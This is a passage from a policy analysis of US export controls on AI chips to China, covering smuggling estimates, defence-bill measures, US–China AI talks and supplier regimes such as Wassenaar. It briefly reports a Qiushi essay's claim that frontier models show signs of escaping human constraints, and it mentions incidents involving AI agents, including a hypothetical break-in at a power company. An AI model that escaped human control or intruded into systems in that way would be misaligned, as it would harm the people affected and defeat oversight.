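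In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, this time for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the threshold set in 2022. The formal policy followed in January 2026.

On 19 November 2026, Representative Brian Mast publicly released normally confidential licensing records that showed how BIS had used the new policy. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help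 with its sales.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent were each cleared for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, if one counts their subsidiaries. Alibaba could buy 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as companies linked to China's military, which all four together makes

150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000 = 272,000 chips,

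or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The share is right, but these were approvals, not deliveries. Some of the buyers also joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences.

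The records, dated 11 May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that companies had begun shipping but had sent "very few" chips. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping them. The Commerce Department defends its decisions by citing the January rule's security conditions, which include screening procedures at the Chinese buyer.

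China received far less computing power than the United States offered, partly because its government had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have exceeded any plausible estimate of how many were smuggled in a year.

### How many chips get through

Smuggling is hidden, so every estimate of its scale depends on assumptions. The most cited estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from reported cases and had to judge how much of the trade goes unreported. BIS's approvals of late 2025 and early 2026 covered more than six times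 as many chips as the median estimate.

The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost between $31,000 and $62,000, that is 16,000 to 32,000 chips, or 65,000 to 130,000 a year at the same pace. That yearly rate is roughly in line with the 2024 estimate, though these chips were mostly newer and faster.

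Court cases give firmer evidence about individual schemes, but until a court rules, that evidence is only of what prosecutors allege. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. It added Shao to an existing case against two former officials of the server maker Super Micro. Each man faces three counts of conspiracy, one to violate the Export Control Reform Act, one to smuggle goods and one to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

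Prosecutors allege that Shao used front companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, and for customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, the department says in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). At $31,000 a chip, that would buy at most 80,000 chips, and fewer after subtracting the cost of the rest of each server.

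Megaspeed's own deals with Nvidia were larger, reportedly totaling $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But a cloud company in Singapore could legally buy such chips and, until November 2026, rent them to most Chinese customers, so the $12 billion is not the value of smuggled chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

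The case also shows that punishment can come long after suspicion. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department took over the criminal inquiry. Shao was indicted about a year and a half later. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's statement on the investigation did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

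BIS has fewer than 600 staff to cover every dual-use item the United States exports. Grunewald and Fist noted that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress gave the agency $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Shao case alone were allegedly worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. Hiring more inspectors would be a cheap way to raise *p* and would not require any other government's signature, though the inspectors would need a government's permission to work on its territory.

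Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. That is about seven times as many as a Chinese customer can now rent before the data center needs a license. Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, but it may well exceed what they get from smuggled chips.

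### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China clearly has less computing power than the United States. Gomes cites national estimates that China has about a fifth of the United States' AI computing performance. The gap between individual sites can be wider. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

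China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the 910C, in 2026. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, forecast that Huawei's total output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. This is a forecast by someone who favours strict controls, but even a share several times higher would leave a wide gap.

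Much of this comes from controls on chipmaking machines, some of which are older than the 2022 rules. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, so Chinese factories have to make AI chips with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but a ban on machines limits how many chips Huawei can supply.

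The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In November 2026 a group of US senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag since 2023 at seven months. Lamberth and Scharre expected successful controls to lock China out of the most advanced capabilities, but that has not happened.

A rough calculation suggests why a large shortage of chips produces a short delay. Epoch AI has found that the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. Take four, and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency from MIRI's draft. Effective compute then grows by 4 × 3 = 12 times a year. If Chinese developers use the same methods with a fifth of the compute, they need fivefold growth to reach the point where the Americans are today, and

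12^0.65 ≈ 5,

so they are 0.65 years, or about eight months, behind. Now suppose that without any controls they would have had half as much compute as the Americans. The lag would be a little over three months (12^0.28 ≈ 2). On these assumptions the controls account for between four and five months of the delay.

The match with the observed lag is partly luck, because national totals are a poor guide to the size of one company's largest training run, and the figure of one half is a guess. American companies had a lead before 2022 and have spent much more on data centers since, so some of the gap would exist without the controls. China has also widened it by discouraging Nvidia purchases. But Chinese developers learn from published research and can train on the answers of American models, which shortens the lag.

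The best direct evidence that the controls matter comes from the people they restrict, such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A chip shortage also limits how many people can use a model and how many copies can work at once, but comparisons of the best models don't measure either limit. As AI agents do more of the research at leading companies, the limit on copies may matter more than it did when DeepSeek released R1.

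The controls seem to have deprived China of a great deal of computing power and delayed its best developers by some months. They would probably have had a larger effect if the US government had designed the first threshold better and dealt with overseas rental sooner.

### Three bills in the defence bill

Congress is close to taking some of these decisions away from the White House. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. As of 9 December neither chamber had passed that text, but the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

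The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. That would make it harder to reverse policy as happened with the H20 and H200. But the fixed ban reportedly covers Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation newer than the H200, so it would not by itself end the licences BIS granted under the January policy.

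The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips, which should raise the chance of catching smugglers. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to use licences to control remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

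The three measures were in trouble for months. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Beijing denounced the new measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them in July 2026 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

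That changed after a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information. Shortly before that hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved including the three bills in the defence bill. The Senate still has to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

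## What the main governments want

Congress can tighten American export controls without another country's consent, but a treaty, or controls that other suppliers also applied, would need the consent of governments that disagree about the dangers of AI and who should have it. A government's speeches are weak evidence of what it would accept, so they need to be checked against what it has signed, voted against and licensed.

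### The United States

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Earlier that month he had called fears about AI a hoax. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed global regulation but said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

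American conduct mostly matches this. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. A year later it voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI; only Paraguay joined it, and the appointments passed 117 to 2. Yet in the same month it endorsed the New Delhi AI summit declaration, whose commitments were voluntary. The administration seems to object more to international bodies with any authority over AI than to joint declarations.

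The US government wants some safeguards with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads that effort, but he does not advocate slowing down. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he said the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). A government with these priorities can accept a hotline or an exchange of testing methods, because neither slows American companies, but a cap on training would slow them.

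A different president might want more but would still need the Senate's approval for a treaty, which takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. Neither party comes close to that alone. A political declaration needs no vote, and the Commerce Department can change most export controls by publishing a rule. American law therefore makes a treaty much harder to achieve than extended export controls.

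### China

China calls for shared rules far more often than the United States does, but it has given few details about limits on its own companies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would coordinate rules and standards and help developing countries use AI, but they did not describe any inspection role.

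President Xi Jinping called for common governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and warned against "new historical injustices" in the AI era (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

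In November the language became much more alarming. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

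The party uses its journal Qiushi to tell its own officials what to think, so the essay's warning makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders regard loss of control as a Western preoccupation. But neither the essay nor any of Xi's speeches contains an offer to cap training runs or admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centers.

China's interest in global rules is also partly commercial and diplomatic. As a target of chip controls, it gains from the principle that nobody should monopolise AI, and an organisation in Shanghai would give it influence over standards. Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the bilateral talks because it feared that Beijing was winning. Asia Times found a consensus among them that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

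The United States and China have behaved more alike on military AI than their speeches suggest. At a summit on the subject in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding text that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but neither government did.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The White House and the State Department sent specialists to discuss risk, while Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Chinese side treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats.

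The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration. In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted there, expected little from a first meeting beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, without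 saying what the consensus was.

Each side had a complaint about the other's companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Their worry was reasonable after the year's incidents with American AI agents, and it contradicts the usual American view that China will never accept rules.

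On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents, which ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes as those that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

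Xi came to the White House four days later. Hours before they met, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. But according to Stan, the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi said in the 90-minute meeting that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control". The ministry also reported that Trump said AI concerned the future of humanity and the two countries should cooperate more on it.

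The White House released the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

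The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying it respected the term and attached importance to Trump's use of it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The White House uses the term for all AI, so a ban on developing "super intelligence" could have almost any scope unless it came with a narrower definition, like the one in MIRI's draft.

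For the channel to be useful, both sides need to know when to use it, but Berkowitz notes that the governments had not said which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. A week after the fact sheet, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the notification system as a proposal the United States had yet to make.

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about how deep their differences ran, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the two countries would discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them. The text the Treasury released on 11 November gave no start date for the alert channel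 and no procedure for handling an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese customers took effect that day.

Trump told NBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements.

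The official Chinese report is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In its only sentence on AI, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not mention guardrails, an agreement on military AI or the incident channel. According to EconoTimes, the foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but describes no specific mechanism.

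| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet | Foreign ministry's September account | Written, in separate national texts |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet | Announced in September | Agreed, with no published procedure |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's November speech | Not in Xinhua's Shenzhen report | An American plan |
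| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's television interview | Not in Xinhua's Shenzhen report | Spoken and undefined |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview | Only a general call for human control | Spoken, by one side |

The leaders may have discussed the commitment even though the Chinese summary omits it. Xinhua's report is short, and Bessent had little reason to invent a promise that Xi could deny. But nobody can hold either country to a commitment that only an American official has described.

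Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any" military decision, then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally said neither side should launch a major operation without a human. The last version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. It goes beyond the 2024 understanding because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it doesn't address most of the concerns of campaigners against autonomous weapons.

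The meeting also showed that the two leaders have much to bargain over besides AI. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. A quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could stop the AI talks even if neither government had changed its position on AI. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

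### The European Union and Britain

The EU comes closest to wanting both routes. It has the AI Act and a common dual-use control list, and it has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention. In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

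That dependence bothers European leaders. At their first long discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). A cap on training at today's level would suit Europe, which regulates large models but builds few. It would also keep Europe behind the United States and China, which is awkward for governments about to spend heavily on catching up.

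Britain has the most developed plan for an agreement among governments. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

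Britain has changed direction since February 2025, when, under a different prime minister, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Burnham now wants international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee asked for a law in September. But a government that has not yet put binding rules on its own companies has less to offer in a negotiation, and if the compact fails, Britain could end up with neither international principles nor a law of its own.

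The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, since its members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. But it cannot make binding law, and it works by consensus, so Britain will need wording that Trump accepts. He may accept "human control", since Bessent uses similar language. Independent checks will be harder to agree on unless each country does its own. Any scheme to track chips would also need Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members.

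### The countries that make the chips

The United States needs the help of four other governments to keep advanced chips scarce, and so far it has obtained that help mainly through pressure and bilateral bargaining.

The Netherlands has restricted exports of ASML's lithography machines step by step, most recently bringing more of the older models under its own licensing in 2024, but China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. In the autumn of 2025, Dutch ministers took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China retaliated by stopping exports from Nexperia's factories in China. European carmakers warned within weeks that they would run out of parts, and the ministers suspended the order giving them control in November.

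Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, without naming China as the target. Japan is also exposed to Chinese export restrictions. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use items to Japan for military use. Japan prefers voluntary AI governance. It began the Hiroshima Process, a code of conduct for developers, when it chaired the G7 in 2023.

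South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three main makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. Both also run large factories in China that use American equipment, and since the start of 2026 they have needed annual American permission to keep supplying those factories. South Korea therefore has reason both to follow American controls and to resent them. Its own AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for the largest models, so a treaty built on compute thresholds would add few obligations that Koreans don't already accept.

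Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. It has the strongest interest of the four in keeping China short of chips, because its security depends on the military balance. Taiwan cannot sign a UN treaty, since China treats it as a province and most countries do not recognise it, but it can apply export controls under its own law.

For these governments, wider controls mean lost sales and the risk of Chinese retaliation, while the military benefit goes largely to the United States and Taiwan. They are likely to cooperate most readily when all the suppliers act together, so that no competitor takes the business. A treaty that included China would remove the threat of retaliation, but it might also shrink the market for AI chips everywhere, which no supplier has offered to accept.

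### The countries that host the data centers

Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states want chips, investment and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore's ministers say the country enforces multilateral export controls but has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. They also say companies may not use Singapore to deceive a supplier. In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

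Malaysia has gone further. Since July 2025, it has required anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or moves them through it, to give the authorities 30 days' notice. The rule followed American pressure, but in November 2026 the United States still added Malaysia and Singapore to the places where most buyers need a licence. Governments that cooperate and are then treated as smuggling risks may cooperate less next time.

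The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia accepted conditions to get chips. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and they already let a foreign government set terms for their data centers. They might not find an international agency that asked for similar reports much more intrusive, if membership guaranteed their supply of chips.

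Many of these countries have also joined Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on secure AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The group could become the core of a new supplier regime. It promises its members trade and investment, and has no rules on how anyone develops AI.

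### Access and a vote

India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that stressed wide access to AI. It joined Pax Silica the same week. India has refused for more than half a century to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminating between countries that already had nuclear weapons and those that didn't. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep their lead but required everyone else to stop would invite the same objection, as would MIRI's governing council, with its two permanent members.

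Brazil puts more weight on the United Nations. As host of the BRICS summit in July 2025, it issued a joint statement with China, India, Russia and others calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Under the November 2026 chip rule, most Brazilian buyers need permission from Washington. Much of Brazil's case for a global body is that it had no say in that policy.

Most poorer states have even less influence. In 2024, a UN advisory body compared seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, or 61%, took part in none of them. These governments mostly ask for computing power, training and a say in decisions. Few of them could build a frontier model, so a cap would have little direct effect on them, but they would want something in return for enforcing it. China's 28 partnerships and the access to computing in Belfield's plan for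 an international agency are both offers of that kind.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence on risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss that summary. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

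Neither body can make rules. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They give every country a voice, and over time the panel could build agreement about the danger, which is important for a treaty. But the United States voted against the panel's members, so it is unlikely to accept the panel's findings as grounds for limiting American companies.

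### Where interests meet and where they conflict

No government gains from an AI system that nobody controls. Xi, Burnham and Bessent have said that humans must stay in charge, and Qiushi has published the argument that losing control could end in extinction. But mutual restraint is stable only if both leading governments believe in the danger. Chinese statements have moved toward acknowledging it, while Trump has called the fear a hoax. As long as they disagree, their shared interest in keeping control can support talks about testing and oversight but probably not a cap.

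Governments can more easily agree on accidents, because they can want to hear about them without believing that AI could cause extinction. A break-in by an American AI agent at a Chinese power company could look like an attack by the American state, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. The planned channel could carry such calls between two countries, but it would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. A broad treaty on reporting incidents would cover such cases and require very little of the leading powers. Britain's compact includes the same idea.

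Both governments also want to keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon. Export controls and a treaty could work together here. An effective supplier group for chips needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but one for capable models might need only the United States and China at first, since their companies make nearly all of them. If both countries required tests for dangerous abilities before a developer released or exported a model, much of the world would benefit without signing anything. China's draft export list could serve this purpose, but the United States no longer has an equivalent.

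Military rivalry makes a treaty harder to agree on. American officials want a lasting lead and Chinese officials want to end it, so Washington would prefer a limit that froze current positions, while Beijing would prefer one that let China catch up first. The same conflict limits what export controls can achieve. The United States can ask its allies to join controls meant to slow China's military, but it cannot ask China, so the controls leave out one of the two main suppliers of models.

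Competition for market share divides allies as well as rivals. Nvidia wants Chinese customers, ASML sells machines to China, and Chinese developers give away models that compete with American ones. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best chip they may buy with a licence, because they want to build their own. If he is right, American companies are losing that market anyway, which weakens both the commercial argument against stricter controls and the leverage the controls provide.

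Nearly every government objects on grounds of sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. The United States objects to a global regulator, China to foreign control over its supply of technology, India to being put in a permanent second class of countries, and Singapore to enforcing other countries' laws. Inspections inside American and Chinese laboratories would offend the two states that a treaty most needs. Wider American export controls offend the middle powers, which already have another supplier of models and may one day have another supplier of chips.

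## What earlier treaties and supplier groups show

Governments built joint controls on nuclear, chemical and military technology despite disputes over sovereignty and lost sales. Four informal supplier regimes coordinate these controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (formed in 1975), the Australia Group (1985), the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996).

According to SIPRI, the members of each regime decide by consensus what belongs on its common lists, and each government applies the lists through its own law. Wassenaar members also tell each other about certain exports they have refused. Many states outside the regimes copy the lists, and Wassenaar holds regular talks with 45 of them, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat.

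### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, under a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty. In later years it had 17 members, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

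CoCom had only 14 staff in the 1980s and no power to punish anyone. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers, which American officials said made Soviet submarines harder to detect. In 1988 the US Congress punished Toshiba Machine by banning imports from the company for three years. The allies also suspected Washington of delaying European sales while approving similar American ones.

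A common enemy, the Soviet bloc, and American leverage held CoCom together. That leverage included a 1951 law that threatened to cut aid to countries trading with the bloc. After the bloc collapsed, the members lost their reason for keeping the committee and disbanded it on 31 March 1994.

The Wassenaar Arrangement began two years later with 33 founding members, including Russia, the main target of the old controls. Its lists apply to exports to any country. Its founding text makes approving or refusing a sale the "sole responsibility" of each member. Members can no longer block one another's sales, and none faces a penalty for approving a bad one. But because the group decides by consensus, any member can block a new entry on the lists.

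Wassenaar now has 42 members, but China is not one of them. According to SIPRI, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s and applied to the other three regimes, but existing members worried about its record on proliferation, and China gradually lost interest. Members can relax the entry criteria when they want to. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* says that members must belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or act in accordance with it, and India, which has never signed the treaty, joined in 2017.

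This membership is poorly suited to controlling AI chips. Russia can veto a control on them, though it makes no advanced ones. Taiwan, which makes most of them, is not a member, and neither are Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the chips go.

### Russia's veto and the ways around it

After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the consensus rule to block several major additions to Wassenaar's lists. Other members had wanted to control quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and certain industrial 3D printers. The group kept working, and SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes "incremental updates" to the regimes' lists during 2025.

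The Wassenaar Arrangement's most recent plenary with published results, held in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, made modest updates to its control lists. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors. It mentions neither AI nor advanced chips. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

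Members that wanted more controls acted without Russia, an approach often called "Wassenaar minus one". Spain and the Netherlands were among the first to put items blocked at Wassenaar on their national lists. In September 2024 the United States required a licence to export certain quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items to any country, then exempted partners with comparable controls. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this a new plurilateral regime. The regime has no founding document or meetings. A country joins by changing its own law and gets easier trade with the United States in return.

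European Union members belong to Wassenaar individually. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) explains that the Commission can generally add items to the common EU list legally only to match what members have accepted in the international regimes. At least seven countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had therefore adopted national lists, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* says could differ in wording and coverage. The Commission feared that an exporter could move an item to an EU country that did not control it and ship it from there.

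On 23 May 2025 all the EU member states told the European Commission that they had accepted "further commitments", also as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items. Wassenaar as a whole had not agreed to such commitments, but *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) treats them as a sufficient basis for extending the EU list. From 15 November 2025, exporters throughout the EU needed a licence for quantum computers, various chipmaking tools and some advanced computing chips.

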